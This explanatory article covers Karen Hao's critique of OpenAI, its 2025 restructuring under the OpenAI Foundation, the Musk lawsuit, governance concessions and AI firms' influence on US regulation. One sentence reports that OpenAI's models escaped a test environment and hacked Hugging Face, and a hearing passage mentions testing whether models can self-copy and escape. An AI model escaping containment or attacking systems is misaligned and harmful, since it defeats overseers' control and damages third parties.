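# Karen Hao on OpenAI's For-Profit Restructuring and the Governance of AI

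## Karen Hao and the restructuring of OpenAI

Karen Hao is an American journalist who has written about artificial intelligence since 2018. Her book *Empire of AI* (2025) is a history of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. By March 2026 investors valued its business at $852 billion, and the charity still formally controlled it. Hao argues that the charity did not restrain the business, that AI companies shape the rules meant for them, and that the people whose data, labour, land and water AI uses should govern it. The first claim is hard to judge without knowing OpenAI's legal form, which changed in 2019 and again in 2025.

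### Hao's reporting

Hao worked at MIT Technology Review from 2018 to 2022, rising to senior editor for AI. In August 2019 she spent three days inside OpenAI, and she told PBS that she was the first journalist to profile it. She chose that moment because OpenAI had just placed a for-profit business inside the nonprofit. She thought this suggested "some kind of commercial intent later on", while executives and employees insisted that the mission was the same. She then covered American and Chinese technology companies for The Wall Street Journal, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation, and wrote for The Atlantic in 2023 and 2024. She now works freelance.

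OpenAI declined to cooperate with the book, so Hao relied on interviews and internal records. According to The Nation (2025), she interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI executives and employees and used company memos and Slack messages. Sources differ on the overall total. Big Think reports more than 260 people employed by or close to the company, while other accounts give 300. Both could be right if the higher figure counts interviews and the lower one counts people. Hao also reported from countries including Kenya and Colombia, where she looked at the low-paid contract work behind AI systems. The book won the National Book Critics Circle Award for nonfiction, and in December 2025 Hao corrected a figure in it on a Chilean data centre's water use.

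### The charity and its capped-profit arm

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and nine others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. Backers pledged $1 billion but had given only $133 million by 2021.

A nonprofit of this kind has no owners, so its directors choose their own successors, and nobody may take out a profit. The law requires it to use its assets for a charitable purpose. OpenAI's stated purpose is to make sure that everyone benefits from artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it means AI that works largely on its own and does better than people at most jobs of economic value. If the directors stray from that purpose, the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, are the main officials who can take them to court. Donors and members of the public generally cannot sue on the charity's behalf, though courts allow exceptions.

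By 2019 OpenAI wanted money from investors and equity to offer researchers whom rival companies could pay in shares. It set up a partnership, OpenAI LP, in which investors and employees could hold stakes, and capped their returns at 100 times the sum invested. Someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and more than $13 billion in all.

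Investors could now make money, but they could not choose who ran the company. The nonprofit owned the entity that managed the partnership, and Microsoft's minority stake carried no vote. Most of the nonprofit's directors had to have no financial interest in the business, and those who did have one had to abstain from certain votes. Lawyers and commentators call this arrangement nonprofit control, meaning the power of OpenAI's charity to appoint and remove the directors of the business beneath it. The ability to sue changed little. Investors could enforce their contracts, but the partnership's formal duty was to the nonprofit's charter, and the attorneys general could still hold the charity's directors accountable.

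In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, citing a lack of confidence in him. He returned five days later with a largely new board. Only the people who held the power to appoint had changed, not the legal structure, and observers still disagree about what the episode shows about nonprofit control.

### The restructuring, December 2024 to October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its capped-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The directors decide how much weight to give the purpose, and a controlling shareholder can strongly influence that decision. OpenAI's leaders said they needed the change to raise more capital.

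Under the plan, the nonprofit would have given up control in exchange for shares and used that wealth for separate charitable work in fields such as science and education. Shareholders would have elected the directors, as in an ordinary company, and received profits without a cap. The right to sue would also have changed, because Delaware's corporation statute allows only shareholders who together own at least 2 percent of a PBC to sue its directors for neglecting the public purpose. The attorneys general would have kept their authority over the charity, but the charity would no longer have controlled an AI company.

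Former employees were among the critics. In an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, opponents asked the two attorneys general to step in. They argued that the plan was illegal and that no amount of equity could make up for the nonprofit's loss of control, since it could best serve its mission by directing the business itself. Twelve former employees also filed a brief in an existing lawsuit against the company by Musk, who had left the board in 2018.

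On 5 May 2025, OpenAI replaced its plan for a complete split with a hybrid, The Decoder reported. It would still create a PBC, but the nonprofit would keep control of it. Microsoft took longer to agree. The company reportedly had a claim on roughly 49 percent of OpenAI's profits under the old terms, and Fortune (2025) described the nearly year-long talks with it as the main obstacle to a deal. The two sides reached a provisional agreement in September. Before the deal closed, OpenAI said the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion.

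The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025, after both attorneys general had approved it and OpenAI had accepted the California attorney general's conditions in a memorandum of understanding. The capped-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation appoints every director of the PBC and can remove any of them at any time. Profits now belong to shareholders in proportion to their holdings, with no cap. Shareholders who meet the 2 percent threshold can sue over the PBC's public purpose, and the attorneys general retain their authority over the Foundation.

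### Who owns OpenAI and who controls it

Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion when he announced the deal in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025). Microsoft's stake was worth about $135 billion. Both figures imply that the whole company was worth roughly $500 billion.

| Holder | Share of the PBC, October 2025 | Approximate value | PBC directors it appoints |
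|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion | All |
| Microsoft | 27% | $135 billion | None |
| Employees and other investors | 47% | $235 billion | None |

If the PBC paid out $1 billion in dividends, Microsoft would receive about $270 million and the Foundation about $260 million. Microsoft's larger stake does not entitle it to appoint any of the directors, who choose the chief executive, whereas the Foundation can replace the whole board. Under the December 2024 plan, the nonprofit would have kept a claim on profits but lost the power to appoint directors.

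As OpenAI issued new shares, the Foundation's stake fell to about 22.5 percent in 2026 and Microsoft's to about 23.3 percent, but control did not change because the right to appoint directors does not depend on the size of either stake. Taylor also announced that the Foundation would receive additional shares if the company's valuation reached a set milestone. The two boards have largely the same members. As of April 2026, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the board of the PBC.

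Investors can have influence without formal appointment rights. Fortune noted that the new structure gives shareholders a potentially more prominent voice, and that the PBC can issue ordinary equity, which OpenAI needed to raise further billions. Microsoft also has influence through its contracts. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*, reported that Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including any AGI models that an independent panel had verified. OpenAI also agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The companies loosened their partnership in April 2026 and dropped the clause that had left Microsoft unsure of its position if OpenAI declared it had reached AGI.

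### The verdict, the listing and the Foundation's assets

Musk had first sued in February 2024 and moved the case to federal court that August. He had given OpenAI about $44 million between 2016 and 2020 and argued that its leaders had betrayed the charity he had funded. By April 2026 he was asking the court to undo the restructuring, remove Altman from the board and direct any damages to OpenAI's nonprofit.

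The trial ended on 18 May 2026. A nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). The time limit was three years. The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust or unjustly enriched themselves. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, they also did not decide the claim that Microsoft had aided the alleged breach, or OpenAI's counter-argument that Musk's own conduct barred him from relief.

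Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (The Decoder, 2026). The judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because when the time limit ran out is a question of fact, and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer (Fortune, 2026). No appellate ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

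The verdict removed one obstacle to a stock market listing. OpenAI confirmed on 8 June 2026 that it had filed for one, but warned that it could take some time. In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, citing the work required on safety and alignment and the need for industry and governments to cooperate (Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). The listing is now expected in 2027 (Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). It would allow smaller shareholders to sue. Delaware law requires them to hold 2 percent of an unlisted PBC, which is about $17 billion in shares at OpenAI's March 2026 valuation, but accepts a holding worth $2 million in a listed one.

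The Foundation has become the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. The New York Times obtained its tax filing and reported in December 2026 that its interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion on 31 December 2025, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). These interests consisted of $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. Almost all of the Foundation's assets are therefore claims on one company rather than cash. The Foundation started 2025 with about $14 million on hand and gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations during the year. It has since hired more staff and named disease research and reducing AI's harms among its priorities.

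### Hao's main statements by date

- June 2020: in a TEDxGateway talk, *Why We Need To Democratise How We Build AI*, Hao makes an early case for giving more people a part in building the technology.
- 20 May 2025: *Empire of AI* appears. Hao uses "empire" for AI companies that take others' resources, exploit labour, control knowledge and claim a civilising mission.
- After publication: Hao tells Big Think that OpenAI's founders acted out of concern for civilisation but also from a desire to beat, and ultimately dominate, their competitors.
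- 23 May 2025: in a Tech Policy Press interview, *Decolonizing the Future*, she discusses how people can resist the AI "empire".
- 4 July 2025: Democracy Now! carries an interview in which she describes AI as a threat to democracy.
- 28 May 2026: she tells the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that no one is asking whether the technology actually helps people.
- 24 July 2026: in a Bloomberg interview she argues that companies do not have to build AI in the way they do now.

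## Whether nonprofit control restrains OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation can dismiss the whole board of the company it controls, but Hao's history of OpenAI gives reasons to doubt that the foundation would. In her telling, the founders chose the nonprofit form because it helped them compete, and by 2023 so many people's money depended on Altman that the board could not get rid of him.

### Hao's account

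In Democracy Now!'s *Karen Hao on How AI Colonialism Is Threatening the World* (2025), Hao said that Altman came late to AI research, when Google already employed much of the best talent, and that he could not outspend it. He "needed some other kind of ingredient" to attract researchers and win public goodwill, and a charity with a compelling mission served that purpose. Hao pointed to a 2013 blog post in which Altman quoted a line about the most successful people building religions and remarked that founding a company seemed the best way to start a religion.

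An email Altman wrote in May 2015, quoted from court records in the open letter Not for Private Gain (2025), supports Hao's claim that rivalry and recruitment were among the motives. Altman wrote that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a structure in which the technology "belongs to the world via some sort of nonprofit" while staff earned startup-like pay. But he also gave a reason for the nonprofit form that was unrelated to hiring, that no company should own the result. The email doesn't establish which motive mattered more.

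When Hao visited OpenAI in 2019, she found a nonprofit "by name". Its leaders praised transparency and collaboration, but in her view they ran a secretive and highly competitive organisation. OpenAI refused to speak to her for three years after she published her profile. She has since told Big Think that she used to think OpenAI had started well and gone wrong later, but now believes the wish to dominate AI was there from its founding. She said OpenAI dropped its nonprofit side when it became "a hindrance to the original goal".

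Hao's explanation of Altman's 2023 firing follows from this. OpenAI's staff included people who expected AGI to bring utopia and people who feared it would destroy humanity, and both camps told Hao that Altman shared their view. The board leaned towards the second camp. According to Hao, the directors lost trust in Altman when they found inconsistencies in what he had told them, including about who owned certain entities they had thought belonged to OpenAI. In her May 2025 Atlantic extract, which Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes at length, Hao reports that chief scientist Ilya Sutskever told three directors that Altman should not have "the finger on the button for AGI".

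The board then discovered how many people depended on Altman financially. Microsoft relied on him for access to OpenAI's models. Employees were waiting for a tender offer, a chance to sell their shares in the private company for cash, and some stood to make millions. Hao says some may already have committed the money to a down payment on a house. Investors wanted their returns, and rival companies saw a chance to hire the staff away, so a collapse looked possible. Employees, executives, investors and Microsoft all pressed for Altman's return, and he came back.

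The Atlantic extract also includes a cause that has little to do with money. Hao describes "a lack of clarity from the board" about its reasons, and says Sutskever pleaded with the other directors to reconsider once the company seemed about to fall apart. The board might have kept more of the staff on its side if it had explained itself.

Hao's view of the completed restructuring comes from a paraphrase in *How AI Companies Became Empires* by de Haro, who interviewed her. According to de Haro, Hao argues that the deal shows how far OpenAI has moved away from its origins and how hard it is to restrain an empire once it starts to expand.

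### OpenAI's case for restructuring

OpenAI's leaders describe much of the same history as a financing problem. In 2019 the company said it would have to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, staff and supercomputers, because the most impressive AI systems used the most computing power. Altman later recalled someone telling him that too little would happen at a nonprofit and too much at a for-profit, so OpenAI needed something in between.

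By 2025 OpenAI described its hybrid structure as a handicap. In a filing in the Musk case, which the open letter quotes, it said that every significant competitor could offer investors and employees ordinary shares. OpenAI's recent investors had insisted on terms that would release them from some commitments, or let them reclaim their money with interest, if the company did not simplify its capital structure.

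The argument that outside investment could strengthen the nonprofit is a serious one. In its charter, a 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI says that an organisation must be at the cutting edge of AI to influence what AGI does to society, and that advocacy alone would not be enough. Controlling a laboratory that has no money would give the nonprofit little influence. If investors keep the laboratory at the frontier while the nonprofit keeps its control and a large shareholding, the nonprofit gains influence and has more to give away. OpenAI predicted that the result would be "one of the best resourced non-profits in history", and a spokesperson told Fortune that the nonprofit "will be strengthened".

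The financial half of that prediction has largely come true. The charity reportedly held a stake of about 2 percent in 2023, although it was also entitled to all profits above the investors' caps. The restructuring gave it 26 percent, and OpenAI announced $25 billion in future spending on health and on technical work to make society more resilient to AI. Outsiders cannot judge whether the new stake is worth more than the old right to profits above the caps, because OpenAI has not published the caps' details.

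Investors sharply raised their valuation of OpenAI within months of a deal that left the charity in control. OpenAI can evidently attract capital under nonprofit control, as it now says, but it did not assume this in its December 2024 plan. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman conceded in May 2025 that fundraising would "maybe be easier" for a "fully normal company", but cited the mission as a reason not to become one.

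### The case for a legal duty

*Not for Private Gain* was signed by, among others, ten former OpenAI employees who had left between 2018 and 2024, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart. It focuses on who owes a duty to the public and who can enforce that duty. It does not claim that a commercial company could never build AGI responsibly.

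In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a Delaware court held that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose and protect the charity's assets. A transaction that clearly threatens the purpose is not binding, even if directors with no personal interest approve it. The attorneys general can enforce the duty. In a PBC with no charity above it, only shareholders could sue the directors, and the letter's authors expected them to do so mainly to push for higher returns.

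To show why no payment could make up for lost control, they asked readers to imagine a nonprofit devoted to the safe development of nuclear technology that controlled the Manhattan Project in 1943 and sold it to a company to pay for other good works. The proceeds might do good, but they would not serve the purpose for which donors had funded the nonprofit.

They replied that the argument from competition assumes humanity is better off if OpenAI reaches AGI before its rivals, which they doubted because of the company's record. OpenAI had reportedly cut back its safety testing, and it had broken a promise to give 20 percent of its computing power to the team working on AGI safety. If the aim was to keep an American company ahead of China, the charity could lend its researchers and computers to another American laboratory. OpenAI's charter already commits it to stop competing with and start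 helping a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI.

According to the letter, OpenAI had explained why investors disliked the profit caps, but not why removing the caps meant removing nonprofit control. Investors later accepted a final deal that removed the caps and kept nonprofit control, which strengthened the letter's point.

But the signatories also admitted that the existing safeguards had apparently not stopped OpenAI's management from trying to abolish them. They therefore asked for directors without a financial interest and a board with its own staff, budget and information, in addition to the legal form. Like Hao, they think that OpenAI drifted towards commerce under a charity's supervision. They disagree with her about whether a charity's formal power can ever override commercial pressure when the two conflict. When OpenAI announced its compromise that May, Fortune (2025)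 predicted that the conflict would "fester until the next crisis".

### What the firing and the 2025 negotiations show

In November 2023 the board used its legal power to dismiss Altman, and no investor could outvote the directors. They still lost, because employees could leave and Microsoft and the investors could take their support elsewhere. The crisis is good evidence that the right to remove a chief executive is of little use if using it could destroy the organisation. The Foundation faces a similar risk today, since employees and investors hold shares that they hope to sell after a listing. Scientific American's opinion piece *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* went further and concluded that the nonprofit board was "entirely subordinate to Altman", but that is too broad a conclusion to draw from one crisis that the directors handled badly.

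The attorneys general were in a different position in 2025 because they had no shares in OpenAI, did not need Altman, and could take the charity's directors to court. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who signed the open letter, told 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* that the attorneys general rejected the December 2024 plan, which he called a "flagrant misappropriation". OpenAI gave way on control even though investors were waiting and some of its money depended on a deal. The attorneys general had this leverage only because OpenAI was a charity.

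Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), which four of the campaigners published in November 2025, counts 20 concessions across the California MoU and a parallel Delaware document. Together with the PBC's certificate of incorporation, they set these main terms:

| Subject | What OpenAI accepted | Where it may give way |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security decisions | PBC directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns | The rule does not explicitly cover other conflicts, such as those over lobbying |
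| Safety and Security Committee | This committee of the Foundation's board can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds allow it | An unpublished document from 2024 apparently defines part of its remit |
| Choice of directors | The Foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can dismiss them | A two-thirds shareholder vote can also dismiss directors, up to a third of the board in twelve months |
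| Independence | Most PBC directors must be independent | The PBC's board decides who counts as independent |
| Charter | The PBC adopts the charter, including the promise to help a safer project that is ahead | The promise is not in the certificate of incorporation, so it does not legally bind the PBC |
| Monitoring | Senior executives meet the attorneys general's offices quarterly, and OpenAI gives 21 days' notice of any deal that narrows the Foundation's rights | The offices may rely too heavily on OpenAI's own account of its compliance |

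The safety committee's veto is the most important of these. The campaigners called the outcome a "substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan, yet still "inherently contrary" to the mission. The charity used to manage the whole business and now holds a veto in one area. It also lost its claim to govern AGI. It could previously have decided not to commercialise AGI, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not then cover it.

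One financial term may even weaken the veto. The Foundation receives its additional shares only if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The campaigners worry that this gives the Foundation's directors a reason to prefer speed when caution would better serve the public.

### One group of directors, two boards

A director who sits on both boards must put the mission first at the Foundation but must weigh shareholders' returns at the PBC, except on safety and security. Where the boards have the same members, directors who used the Foundation's power to dismiss the PBC's directors would largely be dismissing themselves.

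The November 2025 statement goes further, arguing that if most of the directors are loyal to the PBC, nonprofit control mainly protects them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. In February 2025, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting powers, possibly to defend against a takeover by Musk. When the deal closed, the advocacy group Public Citizen made a similar objection, warning that the deal would "help entrench unaccountable leadership", as Common Dreams reported. On this view, nonprofit control could shield the company's managers from investors without making them more answerable to the public.

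By October 2026, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sat on the PBC's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign document. The report card links to material on the same file host as a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, from EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations, so the coalition probably wrote it. Its counts and dates are easy to check, but its grades are the opinions of OpenAI's opponents.

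Two bank executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July 2026. Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, joined only the Foundation's board on 9 September. Until then, Zico Kolter had been the only Foundation director without a seat on the PBC's board. The MoU required a second such director within a year, and OpenAI met that deadline about six weeks early.

The report card dismisses Christiano's appointment as public relations. The timing invites suspicion, since the appointment came seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. But the November 2025 statement had said that a new, independent director with relevant expertise would be a sign that OpenAI was taking the Foundation's role seriously, and Christiano appears to fit that description. Two directors cannot outvote nine, but they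 matter more on the safety committee, whose chair cannot sit on the PBC's board.

The report card uses documents from the Musk trial to list OpenAI's deals with companies in which its leaders own shares. The largest is a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, signed about two months after the MoU, when Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held Cerebras equity. The campaigners call this self-dealing. A House committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the SEC to look into Altman's business dealings, but neither step is a finding of wrongdoing. The deals show why it matters that the PBC's board decides which of its own members are independent.

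### Control without ownership

The Foundation's right to appoint directors comes from a special class of stock, Class N, which is separate from its ordinary shares. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), both of EyesOnOpenAI, pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its whole financial stake and still choose the PBC's board. They presented this as a risk that investors should know about before a listing.

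Special stock prevents an investor from buying control by outbidding the Foundation. The Foundation could also sell some of its OpenAI shares without losing control and hold other assets, which would leave it with less to lose from a delayed release. But special stock cannot make directors willing to use their power, and it would have made no difference in 2023, when the board already had an undisputed right to dismiss Altman.

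Outside enforcement has continued since the deal. The California attorney general's office confirmed, in response to a records request from the coalition, that it was investigating OpenAI. In September 2026 it announced that it was investigating the Hugging Face incident. A state can investigate a security failure at any company, so the September inquiry is weak evidence about the value of charity law. But OpenAI owes the regular meetings and the advance notice of changes under the conditions it accepted as a charity.

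### Comparison with other AI companies

Another way to test Hao's claim is to compare OpenAI with similar companies that have other legal forms. Maroussia Lévesque, who teaches law at Queen's University in Canada, made that comparison for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. Google DeepMind belongs to an ordinary corporation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a PBC with a separate trust meant to protect its mission. All three companies say that AI is too important to leave to purely commercial incentives, but Lévesque (2026) writes in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that they end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest" because they need so much capital.

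The finding supports Hao, because if companies with such different structures behave alike, the structures probably have little effect. But the finding cannot show how OpenAI would have behaved without a charity above it, and three companies that compete for the same investors are a small sample. OpenAI had also been operating under the MoU for little more than a year when the study appeared.

Lévesque claims that structure alone does not hold companies to their missions, which leaves room for outsiders to enforce them. In *Coming Soon*, the announcement of the study, Lévesque (2026) expects stock market listings to weaken the incentive to put mission first, but also to give campaigners new tools, such as shareholder activism and the stricter disclosure rules for listed companies.

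### Was defending nonprofit control futile?

The nonprofit still appoints OpenAI's directors and can block a release, so Hao's phrase in her Big Think interview about the company shedding its nonprofit side is wrong as a description of the legal outcome. She does not treat the campaign against the conversion as pointless, however. In the same interview, she named the coalitions challenging it among her reasons for growing more optimistic, as part of the wider grassroots pressure she favours.

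Hao's explanation of the 2023 firing also helps explain why the campaign to petition the attorneys general achieved what it did. The directors gave in to people who depended on Altman for money, but neither the attorneys general nor the campaigners would have lost money if a funding round had collapsed.

However, they mostly won powers for the Foundation's board to use, and nine of the board's eleven members also answer for the PBC's commercial results. Hao's doubts about the charity's everyday influence therefore still stand after the concessions of 2025. They would be harder to justify if the safety committee held back a profitable model, or if an attorney general sued over a breach of the conditions. Kathleen Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, has said her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom".

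## Whether AI companies shape their own regulation

The attorneys general could bargain with OpenAI in 2025 because charity law already bound it. Congress had passed no general law on AI, and Hao argues that AI companies helped prevent one. In June 2025 she described two methods to Democracy Now!, both drawn from Altman's Senate testimony. In 2023 he welcomed regulation but proposed that it focus on models that nobody had built yet. In May 2025 he asked for light regulation, citing China and the burden of fifty sets of state rules. Days later, House Republicans proposed to bar states from regulating AI for ten years.

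### The 2023 hearing

In Hao's paraphrase, when senators asked about jobs, the environment and copyright, Altman told them to worry instead about rogue AI systems escaping from data centres. She says "all the senators" then turned from current to future regulation. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing supports only part of her account.

Senator Richard Blumenthal called job losses his biggest nightmare and asked Altman what his was. Altman replied that GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, would automate some jobs entirely and create better ones. He said softening the effects would require "mostly action by government", a remark CNN (2023) also reported. Another witness, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear. Altman then said the industry could do significant harm to the world, but he did not mention machines escaping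 human control.

On copyright, Senator Marsha Blackburn asked Sam Altman to promise that OpenAI would not train models on musicians' work without their consent. He replied that creators deserved control and a share of the benefits, but made no promise. He was evasive, but he did not change the subject to future models. No senator asked about AI's environmental impact, though Gary Marcus briefly mentioned the effect of training models on the climate.

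Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that some people in the field might use AI to "kill all of us", and to say what rules they would write. Altman proposed independent audits, an agency to license the most capable models, and safety tests, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape "into the wild". He later told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licences were meant for systems approaching AGI, not for models with the capabilities of 2023.

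Altman's answer to Hirono is the best evidence for Hao's reading, because a company gives up little by accepting a licence for products it does not yet sell. But he also supported two measures for current problems, labels on AI-generated images and some regulation of election manipulation. Near the end of the hearing, he said it had mostly dealt with current risks and called that "appropriate". Senator Josh Hawley then listed harms from existing AI, including lost jobs and invasions of privacy.

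### The 2025 hearing and the state-law moratorium

Hao's account of the second hearing is more accurate. Altman had proposed a licensing agency in 2023, but on 8 May 2025 he told Senator Ted Cruz that requiring government approval in advance would be "disastrous" (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025). He also said that complying with "50 different sets of regulations" would be difficult and that he preferred a single, light federal framework (PBS video, *OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman testifies on AI competition in Senate hearing*, 2025). When Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, needed to set AI standards, the other three witnesses said yes. Altman said "I don't think we need it", though he thought it could help (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senator Cantwell Q&A*, 2025).

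Sam Altman told Senator Brian Schatz that self-regulation was not enough and that "some policy is good", but said he had become more afraid of policy going too far. *Sam Altman testifies before Congress for the first time in two years* (Goldman, 2025) reported that he stressed America's need to stay ahead in AI. He had made that argument in 2023, when he warned Senator Peter Welch that a regulator might slow American companies and let China move faster.

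Three days after the hearing, the House Energy and Commerce Committee published its part of the Republican budget bill. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a provision in it that would bar states from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for the bill and later said she had not known the provision was there.

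Hao told Democracy Now! that she had not reported on how the provision got into the bill, but that its appearance so soon after Altman's testimony was "not a coincidence". The dates don't support a direct link. Before Altman spoke, Cruz opened the hearing by praising the 1998 moratorium on internet taxes and promising a bill to prevent "needless state overregulation". He described the tax moratorium as lasting ten years, although Congress first set it at three and later extended it. House members would also have had only three days to hear the testimony and draft a provision in response.

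The evidence of earlier influence is better. In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House proposals for its AI Action Plan, suggesting that companies cooperate voluntarily with the federal government in return for relief from the hundreds of AI bills before state legislatures. It cited competition with China to justify the request. OpenAI had therefore asked for federal law to override state law, known as federal pre-emption, two months before the House provision appeared. This makes industry influence on the provision plausible, but it doesn't show who wrote the text.

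The provision also went further than Altman's request for a single federal framework, because it would have removed state rules without adding federal ones. thezvi thought replacing state laws with a light federal regime was defensible, but called banning them without a replacement "completely insane".

### The China argument

In a 2026 interview with Giussani for the Green European Journal, Hao said Silicon Valley had spent a decade using competition with China to argue against regulation, and that the results had been "consistently the opposite" of its predictions. Companies had said that leaving them unregulated, while restricting exports to China, would make American technology dominant and spread liberal values. Hao said that TikTok had instead become the most popular social media platform, and that Chinese open-source AI models, which anyone can download and run, were gaining users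 even in the United States. She also said that American platforms and AI had helped erode democratic institutions.

The open-source models are her strongest example. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the 2025 hearing that the race would be decided by "whose technology is most broadly adopted in the rest of the world". By that measure, the spread of Chinese models is a setback for the United States. Altman seemed to recognise the problem. When asked about Chinese models such as DeepSeek, he promised that OpenAI would release an open model that summer.

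But American companies still make the most capable models in December 2026, so the prediction has not failed completely. TikTok's success also has little to do with how governments regulate AI. Hao's examples are good evidence that light regulation does not guarantee American dominance. To show that it backfired, she would need a reason to think that stricter American rules would have left Chinese companies with fewer users.

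### Boomers and doomers

Hao thinks the companies' resistance to outside control also comes from what their leaders believe about AGI. She calls the two camps at OpenAI "boomers", who expect utopia, and "doomers", who expect catastrophe. Both believe AGI is possible and coming soon, and that whoever builds it will decide humanity's future. Hao says both conclude that they should control the technology themselves rather than "democratize" it.

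In an interview with Hendrix (2025) in *Decolonizing the Future*, Hao compared AI companies to the British, French and Dutch empires, each of which justified its expansion by claiming to be morally better than its rivals. In her view, OpenAI turned AGI into a race by presenting itself as the good alternative to Google. Each new company could then say it had to grow because a less responsible one might win.

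Some of Altman's 2023 testimony fits this description. He told Senator Cory Booker that only a few companies would be able to train the most advanced models, which he saw as an advantage because the authorities would have fewer companies to watch. But he also said in the same answers that society and governments should decide which values the models follow.

Hao's claim applies better to people who run AI laboratories than to everyone who fears AGI. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who both warn that AI could cause a catastrophe, signed the letter asking attorneys general to stop OpenAI's conversion. They wanted public officials to have more power over a laboratory and did not ask to run one themselves.

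### When influence becomes capture

Companies lobby on almost every law that affects them, so Hao's examples do not amount to regulatory capture by themselves. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues count a policy as regulatory capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers.

The economist George Stigler's 1971 theory of regulatory capture concerned established companies that support strict rules to keep competitors out. Marcus warned of this in 2023, saying that heavy requirements could leave only the big companies in the market. Wei and colleagues use a broader definition that includes lobbying to weaken rules. Under that definition, blocking a rule counts as capture if the companies' influence causes the result and the public is worse off for it; otherwise, it is ordinary lobbying.

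In January and February 2024, researchers conducted 17 interviews with policy experts from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States. None of the experts worked for a company developing general-purpose models at the time. The researchers showed the experts a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

| Channel of influence | Interviews naming it, out of 17 | Examples from Wei and colleagues |
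|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Warning that regulation would lose an "AI arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Paying for research and supplying the computing power it needs |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to prestigious executives and engineers |
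| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |

Both of Hao's methods belong to the first row. Altman's 2023 answers influenced which dangers a licence would cover, and in his 2025 testimony he presented regulation as a risk to national competitiveness. The experts' answers support her view that this kind of influence is common, but they do not measure how well it works, because the researchers counted how often experts named a channel and did not trace any law back to it. The sample was also small and not random.

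Most of the interviewees did not think that companies had captured American AI policy. Their main worry was that capture could lead to weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. They also disagreed about what the public interest was, naming 14 goals for regulation, from preventing harm to encouraging innovation, which makes the first condition for capture hard to prove. The moratorium never became law, so under this definition it was at most an attempt at capture.

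### The companies' case

Wei and colleagues call some industry involvement in regulation "inevitable and desirable" because regulators need technical knowledge that companies have. A rule written without it may require a test that nobody can carry out or fail to cover the most dangerous use of a model.

The case for uniform rules is also reasonable. Michael Intrator, who runs the data-centre company CoreWeave, told the 2025 hearing that a patchwork of regulation would make it harder to build. Marcus, a critic of the industry, had made a similar point two years earlier. He said that if every country or state set its own requirements, companies might have to train separate models for each, at great expense and with a large climate impact.

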